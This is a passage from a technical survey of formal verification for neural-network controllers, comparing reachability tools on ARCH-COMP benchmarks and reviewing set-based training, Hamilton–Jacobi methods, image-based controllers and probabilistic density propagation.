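| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | unknown | unsupported | unknown |

CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve problems in the full comparison. The specification does not hold in four of those ten, so "solved" there means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. Of the eight problems whose specification holds, CLIPPER verified six and CORA verified five. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

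CORA's results also show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. CORA failed on both the cart and the unicycle in the 2025 comparison with OvertPoly, but verified both within 14 seconds in the 2026 comparison, which used CORA's settings from its developers' competition scripts.

CLIPPER still reports each set as a box, so wrapping affects it when the states rotate. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which uses zonotopes, was faster on the unicycle. All the tools in this comparison analysed a discrete-time version of the plant, which moves in straight lines between steps, so the proofs do not cover the continuous motion of the original benchmarks.

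CLIPPER can split neurons but did not do so on any of the twelve problems. On the unicycle, its first pass found only seven undecided neurons, and most of the looseness came from the plant. This might change with larger networks. CLIPPER was also tested on an emergency braking system whose controller works from images generated by a second network. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, some with a simple braking-distance argument that needs no network analysis, and left 2,752 undecided. The image experiments took 120 hours on a graphics processor.

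### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Engineers can also change the controller instead of the analysis. Huang and colleagues did this by retraining a network to lower its Lipschitz bound. Set-based training penalises the size of the enclosure directly. At each training step, it propagates a small set through the network instead of a single input and adds the size of the output set to the training loss.

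Gradient descent can reduce this penalty because the formulas for the enclosure can be differentiated. For example, the zonotope band around an undecided ReLU is 0.5 high for the input range [−1, 1]. If training raises the neuron's bias by 0.5, the range becomes [−0.5, 1.5] and the height falls to 0.375. If training raises the bias by 1, the neuron becomes stable and the band disappears.

Differentiable reachability applies the same idea to the closed loop. It calculates how each weight affects the enclosure many steps later, so training can shrink that enclosure or move it away from the unsafe set. The trained network still needs a separate proof, because a small penalty on the sets used in training guarantees nothing about other sets.

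The penalty can make the controller worse at its task. If every neuron is stable over a set, the network is linear there, so it cannot brake hard on one side of a threshold and coast on the other. A network with a small Lipschitz constant also reacts weakly to disturbances. Take the plant

next x = x + u + w,  u = −kx

where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size. With k = 1, the controller keeps the state within 0.1 of zero. With k = 0.5, the state can drift almost 0.2 away.

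The amount of performance lost in training also depends on the analysis. If the analysis treats state and command as independent, a larger k makes the enclosure grow faster, so training would push k towards zero and switch the controller off. Training would instead favour k = 1, which also gives the best controller here, if the analysis accounted for the command's dependence on the state.

Training for robustness can make verification much faster. On a navigation benchmark, CLIPPER took 865 seconds for a standard network and 105 seconds for a robust one. Akinwande and colleagues do not report how well the two networks navigate, so it is unclear from their results whether robust training made navigation worse.

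### Solving for a value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids wrapping because it does not propagate sets. It computes a value for every state, namely the smallest safety margin the system could have between now and the horizon. Let m(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the unsafe set, with a minus sign if x is inside. The calculation starts at the horizon T and works backwards:

V_T(x) = m(x)

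V_t(x) = the smaller of m(x) and the lowest V_(t+1)(f(x, w)) over all disturbances w

A starting state x is safe if V₀(x) is positive. If each step multiplies x by 1.1 and every state from 2 upwards is unsafe, then m(x) is 2 − x. Over five steps, V₀(x) is 2 − 1.61x for positive x, so every start between 0 and 1.24 is safe. The value function covers every starting state, so the analyst does not have to choose an initial set beforehand.

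In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The classical version also maximizes the value over the possible commands at each moment, so its solution describes the best possible controller. If that solution is negative at a starting state, no neural network can guarantee safety from there.

The usual way to compute V is to store its values on a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 values. The cruise control problem has six state variables and would need 10¹² values, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The 12-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴. The FABRIC paper (Akinwande et al.) notes that these methods suit backward analysis and have strong theoretical guarantees, but high-dimensional grids make them computationally demanding. Finer grids bring the computed values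 closer to the true ones, but a proof based on any grid also needs a bound on the error between grid points.

A neural network can replace the grid if it is trained to nearly satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at many randomly chosen states and times. The memory it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables, but the result is not sound by itself. If the learned value at some state is 0.1 and the true value is −0.05, the method declares an unsafe start safe. A small error at the training points does not rule this out elsewhere.

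Subtracting a proven bound on the error would restore soundness. Finding such a bound requires verifying the learned network over the whole state space, which is itself hard. Testing the network on random states takes much less computation but gives only a statistical guarantee.

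## What can worst-case tools verify in 2026?

The ARCH competition, which includes the cruise control problem, gives the most direct comparison of worst-case tools. Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results in July. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The 12 benchmarks make up 23 cases, because some have several controllers or starting conditions. Together, the tools verified 14 cases and falsified seven. No tool verified or falsified the other two, spacecraft docking and the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

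Some of these verdicts cover less than the original problem. Eight of the 23 cases concern a system that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot may follow most advice with any of three accelerations, and the specification must hold for every choice. The tools instead checked one fixed strategy at a time, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, the system is safe under the first strategy but unsafe under the second, so the original specification fails. For −19.5, it is safe under both, but this doesn't prove the original specification because a pilot could mix the accelerations in a way that neither strategy covers.

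JuliaReach's proof for the unicycle, the car model with a small error in its acceleration, has a similar gap. The tool's developers treated the error as an unknown constant, so the proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

### The harder benchmarks

The table lists verdicts and times for the cases that best separate the tools. A dash means that the tool has no entry.

| Problem | State variables | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
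|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 30 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | unknown |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 30 | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown | – |
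| Docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |

The quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, is controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there when the three positions and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to verify this and took about 100 times as long as CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach could verify the controller only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, which is a trillionth of the six-dimensional volume.

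CORA's success does not carry over to the discrete-time version of this problem in the CLIPPER comparison.

In the navigation problem, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The problem has a standard controller and a robust one produced by set-based training, both with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

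The standard controller may be no harder to check by simulation than the one with set-based training. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), the statistical tool GoTube took 5 seconds for each controller. Its verdicts hold with 90 per cent confidence, so they are weaker than the proofs, but the equal times suggest that set-based training mainly makes the enclosures tighter.

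### Why the cart-pole and docking problems remain open

The cart-pole controller must move the cart to the middle of its rail and bring the pole upright within eight seconds. For the next two seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so an analysis of the full ten seconds passes through the network 500 times.

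CORA verified this only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its radius in each of the four dimensions, leaving 2.6 per cent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent commands make the enclosures too loose. GoTube verified the full initial set in 40 seconds in 2024, again with 90 per cent confidence. The controller therefore probably works, and the proof is missing because the sound tools are limited.

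In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. Its speed has to satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

for 40 seconds. The plant is linear and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. No sound tool has verified it for the full initial set in any of the last three competitions.

The 2026 report gives two explanations. CORA's developers write that the reachable set "explodes over time" although the simulations look stable. The report's summary instead cites the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares.

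JuliaReach's results support the first explanation. The tool verified the same nonlinear specification in 7 seconds once its developers halved the range of initial velocities, so the nonlinearity alone cannot be the obstacle.

The initial set also leaves very little room for error. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. The nearest corner is at a distance of 99, so the speed limit there is 0.403, while the highest initial speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates this speed by 2 per cent violates the specification. Halving the initial velocities lowers the highest speed to 0.198 and makes the gap between it and the limit 28 times as large.

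### When the command changes continuously

The current version of immrax cannot model a command that stays constant between updates, so its developers assume that the network updates the command continuously. This assumption changes the closed loop, and either loop can be safe when the other is unsafe.

A plant with one state variable shows the difference between updating commands continuously and holding them between updates. Let x′ = u, with controller u = −x and initial state x = 1. With continuous updates, x falls to e⁻¹, or about 0.37, after one second. If the plant holds each command for half a second, x falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, because each command stays at its initial strength while x shrinks. A requirement that x be below 0.3 after one second therefore holds with the held commands but fails with continuous updates. With u = −3x and one command per second, x overshoots zero,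 going from 1 to −2 and then to 4, while continuous updates would bring it smoothly toward zero.

This happened in the single-pendulum benchmark, where the angle must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the controller with its command updated every 0.05 seconds. In immrax's version, the command updates continuously, and a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set enters the allowed range after the half-second deadline. The "falsified" result from immrax is therefore correct for its version of the problem.

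The results table marks the attitude control property as falsified by immrax, but this is probably a mistake, because its developers write that they verified it. The property is that a rotating body avoids a small unsafe set for three seconds. The same contradiction appears in the previous year's report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), whose summary mentions counterexamples. Neither report describes a violating run for attitude control, although both describe one for the pendulum. The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion, because it ends with a request to show that the specification does not hold.

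### How much has changed since 2024

The first competition, in 2019, had five benchmarks, and its three tools verified fewer than two each on average. The 12 benchmarks and the hardware have stayed the same since 2024, so results from then on can be compared directly. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CORA | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
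| Navigation, standard | CORA | unknown | 423 | 412 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | JuliaReach | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| Docking | CORA | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Individual tools have become faster, but the sound tools together can still settle only the same cases as in 2024. For example, CORA first verified the standard navigation controller in 2025, but CROWN-Reach had verified it a year earlier in 130 seconds.

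Some of the speed-ups are smaller than they look. Sasaki and colleagues highlight that JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but it had taken only 25 minutes in 2024. Its developers rewrote the underlying libraries partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark in the same year as its sevenfold gain on the quadrotor, so better settings may account for part of that gain.

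The published times also leave out the work of finding those settings. In 2024 the organisers proposed testing the tools on unseen problems without tuning, which would show how well the tools work for an engineer with a new controller. The 2025 and 2026 rounds reused the known benchmarks instead.

All the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation.

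### Controllers that work from images

A controller that uses a camera has thousands of inputs. To analyse the closed loop, the tool also needs a camera model that maps a set of states to a set of images. Two recent approaches build this model differently.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build it from the geometry of the scene. They cut the picture into moving parts, such as a cart and its pole, and describe how each part shifts or turns with the state. The colour of a pixel is then

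α × (colour of the part) + (1 − α) × (colour behind it)

where α is the share of the pixel that the part covers. The method bounds α and the part's colour by linear functions of the part's position and angle, combines the parts, and passes the resulting pixel bounds through the controller with CROWN.

Even a small uncertainty in the state affects many pixels. If a pole is 50 pixels long and its angle is uncertain by 5 degrees, its tip can be anywhere along an arc of about 4 pixels. Each pixel on that arc may show either the pole or the background, so its bounds are wide.

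The team tested six-layer network controllers for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-link arm called Acrobot. The controllers took colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 inputs. The enclosures were useful for several steps but then became loose, especially for Acrobot's second link. Bounding the image took up to 26 seconds per step at the highest resolution.

Larger images tended to give looser enclosures, but the team trained a separate controller for each resolution, so the controllers' behaviour may also have contributed.

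The proof is sound for the rendered scene, but the method needs a known model of the motion and an image that can be split into simple parts. The experiments include no changes in brightness or contrast. Estornell and colleagues therefore consider the method suited to simulation and say that real scenes would need further guarantees.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, replace the camera with a second network that generates a 96 × 96 greyscale image from the state. Training gives more weight to pixels that affect the command and penalises differences between the commands that the controller gives for the original and generated images. The image network and the controller together form one larger network from state to command, whose output existing tools can bound.

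Earlier image networks also took random numbers as input to make their pictures more varied. A verifier has to allow for every value of these numbers, which adds images that the camera would never produce. With the same verification method, the safety-margin bounds for such a network were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those for the new one.

The image and controller networks still cause most of the remaining looseness, so Geng and colleagues account for the images when they split the initial set. Their algorithm tries cutting a piece in half along each state variable, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' commands. It then cuts along the variable with the largest total. This variable may not be visible in any single image, as with the cart's speed, but it can still change later images.

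On a cart-pole with four uncertain state variables, this left 8.2 per cent of the initial set neither proved safe nor proved unsafe after 800 seconds, compared with 21.9 per cent when the algorithm halved every dimension. The property was also much easier than the one in the competition, since the pole had to stay within 12 degrees for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Both image methods compute the range of commands first, so they lose the link between state and command. This adds to the looseness from the images. In the emergency-braking experiment, which also used a learned image network, CLIPPER kept more of this link but still left most of the difficult cells undecided.

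A proof that uses a learned image network applies only to the images that network generates. Geng and colleagues compared runs using these images with runs using the simulators' own. Over 20 starting states, the average difference between the runs was at most 0.8 per cent of the state range on three simple problems and about 4.5 per cent on a braking car. Extending the proofs to the simulators' images would require an upper limit on this difference for every state in the enclosure, which an average over 20 runs cannot provide.

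## How can probability be spread over the reachable states?

Worst-case analysis gives the same result whether half of all runs hit an obstacle or one in a billion does. Density propagation distinguishes these cases by computing how the probability density of the starting states, ρ₀, changes over time.

### Conservation of probability

Imagine a huge number of copies of the closed loop, started according to ρ₀ and all following x′ = f(x), where f already includes the network's command. Copies never appear or vanish, so the probability inside a region can change only by flowing across its boundary. On a line, probability enters the interval [a, b] at the rate ρ(a)f(a) and leaves at the rate ρ(b)f(b):

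rate of change of the probability in [a, b] = ρ(a)f(a) − ρ(b)f(b)

Dividing by b − a and shrinking the interval gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρf)/∂x. With several state variables, each contributes a term of this form, and their sum is the divergence:

∂ρ/∂t + div(ρf) = 0

The Liouville equation describes how a probability density over states changes as the system evolves. *Some Remarks on Controllability of the Liouville Equation* (2024) traces its use in control to Roger Brockett, who studied how to steer a whole density instead of a single state. Brockett pointed out that feedback can generally achieve different things from commands fixed in advance. For the plant x′ = u, a command that depends only on time shifts the density without changing its shape, while the feedback u = −x squeezes it towards zero.

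By the product rule, div(ρf) equals f·∇ρ + ρ div f. The density along a moving run x(t) changes at the rate ∂ρ/∂t + f·∇ρ, which the Liouville equation sets equal to −ρ div f. Solving this gives

ρ(x(t), t) = ρ₀(x(0)) · exp(−∫ div f(x(s)) ds), with s running from 0 to t

The divergence measures how fast a small cloud of neighbouring runs expands. If the cloud doubles in volume, its density halves. In frictionless mechanics the divergence is zero, so the density stays constant along every run.

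The Liouville equation is linear in ρ even when f is nonlinear. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) uses this linearity to describe a nonlinear system with linear equations for infinitely many coefficients. It also notes a link to flow matching, a technique for training generative models.

### Reachable but unlikely

Take the system

x′ = x − x³

with a start anywhere in [−1, 1], all equally likely, so that ρ₀ is 0.5. The states −1, 0 and 1 are at rest, and every other run in the interval moves away from 0 towards one of the ends. Runs cannot cross each other, so the reachable set is exactly [−1, 1] at every time.

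The divergence is 1 − 3x². It is 1 at x = 0, so the density there falls as e^(−t), and −2 at the ends, so the density there rises as e^(2t). By t = 3 the density is about 0.025 at x = 0 and 202 at the ends.

To find the probability between −a and a, trace the run that ends at a back to its start:

x₀ = a·e^(−t) / √(1 − a²(1 − e^(−2t)))

The states in [−a, a] at time t come from the initial states in [−x₀, x₀]. That interval has length 2x₀ and the initial density is 0.5, so the probability of being in [−a, a] at time t is x₀.

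| States | Probability at t = 0 | Probability at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of zero | 10% | 0.5% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 2.9% |
| Within 0.01 of either end | 1% | 67% |

A density describes the state at one moment, so it can understate the probability of failure over a whole run. Suppose the states between 0.5 and 0.6 are unsafe. At t = 3 the probability of being in the unsafe set is 0.4 per cent. But every run that starts between 0.03 and 0.5 has passed through the set by then, and some runs start in it, so the failure probability over the three seconds is 29 per cent. In discrete time, adding up the probabilities of being in the unsafe set at each step gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but this counts a run once for every step it spends in the set.

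### When the density breaks down

For a discrete-time loop, next x = F(x), *Safe Multi-Robot Collaborative Transport Using Density Functions* (2026) gives the corresponding rule:

new ρ(x) = ρ(F⁻¹(x)) · |det DF⁻¹(x)|

F⁻¹ traces a state back one step, and the determinant is the factor by which this changes volumes. If each step halves x, tracing back doubles every length, so the density doubles.

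The rule requires F to be invertible, but a ReLU controller can make it non-invertible. For example, the one-neuron loop next x = x − ReLU(x) sends every positive state to zero. If the initial state is uniform on [−1, 1], half of the probability ends up at the single point x = 0, which no density function can represent.

A command that stays constant between updates can have the same effect. Suppose the plant is x′ = u with u = −x. If the plant holds each command for one second, every starting state reaches zero at the end of the first second. If the command updates continuously, the density grows only by a factor of e, about 2.7, in that time. Applying the Liouville equation to a controller that issues commands at intervals therefore means analysing a slightly different loop, as immrax's version of the pendulum benchmark does.

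### Learning the motion and the density together

The density at a single state is easy to compute by simulating backwards to find the starting state, then forwards again while adding up the divergence. A safety question concerns a whole region, which contains many states, so Meng and colleagues train a neural network to replace these simulations.

Their network takes a starting state x₀ and a time t. It returns an estimate Φ of the state at that time and a number z, from which they compute the density factor

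G = exp(t·z)

G stands for the exponential in the Liouville solution, and this form guarantees that it is 1 at time zero. For each system they simulate 10,000 runs, use 80 per cent of them for training, and minimise

λ(Φ − simulated state)² + (∂G/∂t + G·div f)²

summed over all runs and time steps. The weight λ balances the two errors. Training uses no known densities, because the second term only checks whether G obeys the Liouville equation. If only a simulator is available, they estimate the divergence by nudging each state variable by 10⁻⁸. G does not depend on ρ₀, so an engineer can change the starting distribution without retraining.

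To get from single states to sets, they use an existing tool called Reachable Polyhedral Marching, or RPM. For a fixed time, RPM lists the polyhedral cells of the initial set on which the ReLU network is linear, together with the linear map on each cell. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest z in a cell, which gives a range for the density of the states that come from it:

ρ₀(centre of the cell)·exp(t·z_min) to ρ₀(centre of the cell)·exp(t·z_max)

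Multiplying this range by the volume of the cell's image inside the unsafe set gives a probability range, and adding these ranges over all cells gives the total. One formula in the paper uses the volume of the initial cell instead, but the paper's appendix correctly uses the volume of the image.

### Ten systems, four with cells

Meng and colleagues trained density networks for ten systems, five of which had neural-network controllers. RPM could divide only four of the ten density networks into cells.

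| System | State variables | Controller | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | none | yes |
| Double integrator | 2 | neural network | yes |
| Kraichnan–Orszag system | 3 | none | no |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | linear | no |
| Ground robot | 4 | neural network | yes |
| Tracking car | 4 | hand-written | yes |
| Quadrotor | 6 | neural network | no |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | neural network | no |
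| F-16 avoiding the ground | 13 | switching autopilot | no |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | neural network | no |

RPM ran into numerical problems on every system with more than four variables and on two of the smaller ones. (The paper lists five variables for the car, but its equations have four.) So the full method, which gives probability ranges for sets, covers only two loops with neural-network controllers.

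They measured the estimated density's accuracy by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference density. This is the average of ln(reference density / estimated density) over the reference distribution, and it is zero when the two densities match. They computed the reference density by integrating the divergence of the system's vector field along 20,000 to 100,000 simulated runs.

The learned density was closer to the reference than those from histograms, kernel smoothing and a Gaussian-process method. Its divergence from the reference was 99.69 per cent lower than the histogram's on the Kraichnan–Orszag system. On the systems with seven or more variables, where histograms failed, its divergence was 30 to 99.87 per cent lower than kernel smoothing's. In a one-variable test with a known solution, x′ = −x², the density learned from 10,000 runs was more accurate than a histogram of a million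 runs.

The rival methods had less information because they used only the simulated states, while the learned network also used the divergence of the equations of motion. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

For safety, the averaging matters more, because a density can have a very low Kullback–Leibler divergence and still be useless for estimating the probability of rare failures. The average gives almost no weight to rare states. If the true probability of a crash is one in a million and the estimate is one in a billion, this thousandfold error adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence.

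### The oscillator and the robot

The Van der Pol oscillator has no controller, and its runs settle into a closed loop called the limit cycle. Its divergence is 1 − x², where x is the position, so runs spread apart near the middle and bunch together further out. When the starting states are spread uniformly over a square 5 wide, the learned density after 2.5 seconds is high in a band along the limit cycle and low inside it.

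For comparison, Meng and colleagues ran DryVR and GSG, a method that uses simulations to decide where to split. They divided the volume of each enclosure by the volume of the convex hull of sampled states. This ratio rose over the run from 1.97 to 5.30 for DryVR and from 1.76 to 2.81 for GSG, so by the end about 80 per cent of DryVR's set and 64 per cent of GSG's was unreachable.

They also expect worst-case methods to mark the dark interior as reachable, and attribute this to the use of convex shapes. But even a perfect worst-case method would include the interior, because it is reachable. The system maps the inside of the limit cycle onto itself, and the starting square covers nearly all of it.

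In the robot example, a network steers a small vehicle to a goal with an obstacle in the way. Its starting state follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, truncated to a box. As σ falls from 1 to 0.02, the upper figure for the collision probability falls from 0.042 to 0.0000035. For all these distributions, a worst-case method could show only that a collision is possible. Checking all 50 time steps took 0.8 seconds on a 12-core processor, or 0.016 seconds per step, which is shorter than the robot's 0.05-second time step.

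The assumed starting distribution also affects how strongly the states concentrate. For three starting distributions over the same box, Meng and colleagues computed how much of the robot's reachable volume holds most of the probability after one second.

| Mean starting heading | Starting variance | Probability kept | Share of reachable volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 90% | 3% |
| 1.3 | 0.02 | 87% | 11% |
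| 0.2 | 0.1 | 86% | 91% |

An engineer who assumes the first distribution when the third is true would examine only a small part of where the robot actually goes.

### Is this less conservative?

Meng and colleagues describe their results as much less conservative than worst-case analysis. Part of the difference comes from measuring a different quantity. A density lets the analyst discard the unlikely parts of the reachable set, but the set itself stays the same size. A region that holds 99 per cent of the probability can be tiny, but one run in a hundred ends outside it.

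Their probability ranges are also not proven bounds, partly because they are calculated from the initial density at only the centre of each cell. For a normal distribution in one variable and a cell from one to five standard deviations above the mean, the density at the centre times the width gives a probability of 1.8 per cent, but the true figure is 16 per cent. For σ = 0.02, such a cell is 0.08 wide, while the robot's starting positions cover 0.6 in each direction. The figure of 0.0000035 is therefore an estimate and could be well below the true probability. Using the highest density in each cell would prevent this underestimation but give a looser bound.

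The error of the learned network is harder to bound. A theorem in the appendix shows that with enough training runs, a fresh random run is unlikely to violate the learned equations by more than a chosen tolerance. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate the error of a particular trained network. Because it applies to random runs, it would also allow large errors from a small set of starting states. RPM's analysis is exact for the learned network, but the true system may reach states that the network does not predict.

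For the volumes, the appendix compares the method with three worst-case tools, each with a limit of six hours.

| Tool | What it analysed | Reported growth in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | double integrator, retrained tanh controller | 32× |
| ReachNN | double integrator, retrained ReLU controller | 68× |
| Sherlock | learned motion network of the robot | 17× |
| Sherlock | learned motion network of the car | 43× |

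Verisig and ReachNN could not accept the original controller, so Meng and colleagues trained imitations of it. The learned network contains no controller, since it computes the state at time t directly from the starting state. Verisig and ReachNN had to follow the loop step by step, accumulating error along the way. The Sherlock rows give a direct comparison because both methods analysed the same network, but they test only how tightly a tool encloses a network's outputs, not how well it handles loops.

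These tools were also not the tightest available. The double integrator comes from the work on Reach-SDP and Reach-LP, but the comparison includes neither. Verisig 2.0 (2021) and POLAR (2022) have since improved on the old baselines. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines CROWN with Taylor models, as CROWN-Reach does. The large ratios of 2021 show that some enclosures were loose, and tighter enclosures would reduce those ratios without any probabilities.

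The probability of reaching an unsafe set can be computed without the learned density. If the loop has no noise, one can trace the unsafe set back to the starting states that lead there and integrate ρ₀ over them, as Meng and colleagues do in their backward analysis. Only errors in the learned motion then affect the result. When a network has separate outputs for motion and density, the two can contradict each other. If the learned motion doubles a cell's volume, the cell's density should halve, but the network does not enforce this.

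### Exact probabilities for ReLU networks

ProbStar, a set representation that Hoang-Dung Tran and others introduced in 2023, keeps track of the starting distribution throughout. It builds on the star set

{ c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d }

which is like a zonotope whose weights α must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In a ProbStar the weights also follow a normal distribution, and the probability of the set is the probability that Cα ≤ d.

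A linear layer changes c and V but not the weights. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative within the star, the method splits the star in two. One piece gets the inequality that the input is at least zero, and the neuron outputs its input unchanged. The other gets the opposite inequality, and the neuron outputs zero. Every piece is still expressed in terms of the original weights, so its probability can be computed from the starting distribution without a determinant or divergence.

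In the one-neuron loop, let x = α, where α has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The analysis covers starting states in [−1, 1]. The piece with negative α stays where it is, and the piece with positive α collapses to zero. Each piece has a probability of 47.7 per cent, and the remaining 4.6 per cent of the distribution lies outside the analysed interval. The collapse breaks the density rule but causes no difficulty here. If states below −0.9 are unsafe, the unsafe weights lie between −1 and −0.9 and have a probability of 1.3 per cent.

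*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) applied this to ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. For one network and property, it compared the exact mode with ten million random samples and with a faster mode that drops pieces whose probability is below 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Output sets | Time | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 376,352 | 1,287 s | 0.0000091 |
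| Dropping unlikely pieces | 4,874 | 228 s | 0.0000039 to 0.054 |
| Random sampling | – | 223 s | 0.0000004 |

Dropping the pieces made the analysis over five times faster but raised the upper bound to almost 6,000 times the exact result. Each dropped piece is unlikely, but together they hold about 5 per cent of the probability, and the upper bound has to include all of it because the dropped pieces could be unsafe.

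The exact and sampled results do not agree. A violation probability of 0.0000091 should produce about 91 violations in ten million samples, but the sampling found four. Chance cannot explain this gap, so either the two methods used different distributions or one of them contains an error. The analysed input set also covers only 98.7 per cent of the normal distribution. If inputs can fall outside it, the proven upper limit on the violation probability is 1.3 per cent.

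StarV can analyse closed loops only when the plant is linear and discrete-time. On a cruise-control problem with a network of five layers of 20 neurons, it calculated a 0.9512 probability that the loop satisfies its specification, for every horizon from 10 to 50 steps. A competing worst-case tool found that the loop satisfies the same specification from every starting state it analysed. The missing 4.9 per cent is therefore probably the part of the distribution outside the starting set, not a risk of failure. For 50 steps, StarV took 29 seconds and the other tool took 357.

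*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) gives another cruise-control result, the probability that the gap becomes unsafe within T steps and stays unsafe for five more. It is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 1.9 per cent for T = 20 and 1.2 per cent for T = 30. The last two figures cannot both be right as stated, because anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30.

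### Adding up safe and unsafe boxes

ProbStar needs a piecewise-linear network, and its exact mode has to list every relevant piece. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both restrictions by proving boxes of inputs entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes hold 99.2 per cent of the probability and the unsafe ones 0.3 per cent, the violation probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent.

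The algorithm repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box and samples points in it, keeping mainly those whose outputs lie close to the safety limit. A regression tree fitted to these points divides the box into smaller boxes, roughly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The algorithm then uses CROWN to try to prove each smaller box safe or unsafe. The resulting range is sound because the samples only guide the cuts. The method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound, and on ACAS Xu its ranges were mostly tighter than ProbStar's.

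Boxes become inefficient when a network has many inputs. *BaB-prob* (2025) therefore splits undecided neurons instead of input ranges.

A proven range is useful only if it is narrow compared with the probability in question. A range half a percentage point wide can distinguish a violation probability of 2 per cent from one of 10 per cent. If the true probability is around 10⁻⁵, a range of that width shows little more than that the probability is below about half a per cent.

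Li and colleagues and *BaB-prob* both analyse a network on its own. One could write several steps of a closed loop as a single large network, as CLIPPER does, but each extra step adds neurons to bound and can leave more probability undecided.

### Learned densities with error bounds

In *Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Fokker-Planck PDEs*, Kong, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) address the lack of error bounds for learned densities in systems with random noise. Noise adds a term to the Liouville equation that spreads the density out, and the resulting equation is the Fokker–Planck equation. They train one network to approximate the density and a second to approximate the first one's error.

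The second network can learn this error without knowing the true density. Because the equation is linear, the error obeys the same equation, except that the amount by which the first network violates it appears as a known source term. Let e be the true error and ê the learned one. If ê is wrong by less than its own largest value, then

|e| ≤ |ê| + |e − ê| < 2 · max|ê|

so twice the peak of the learned error bounds the true error everywhere in the region.

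Kong and colleagues tested seven systems. The nonlinear ones had only one or two state variables, and the larger ones, with up to ten, were linear. Averaged over time, the bounds were 5 to 21 per cent of the density's peak. They also show how to check the condition on ê from the training loss, but this requires several constants that depend on the equation and the region. In the experiments they confirmed the condition by comparing ê with reference solutions, which an engineer with a new system would not have.

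The bound has the same size everywhere, so it is least informative where the density is low. Suppose the peak density is 1, the bound is 14 per cent of the peak, and the unsafe region has an area of 0.1. The failure probability is then uncertain by up to 1.4 percentage points, which is far too much to show that it is one in a million. Combining the method with RPM would not be straightforward, because the method needs smooth networks and RPM needs ReLUs.

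Density methods can also help identify faults and recover from them. For this purpose, *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) carries the density of a closed loop forward separately for each suspected fault.

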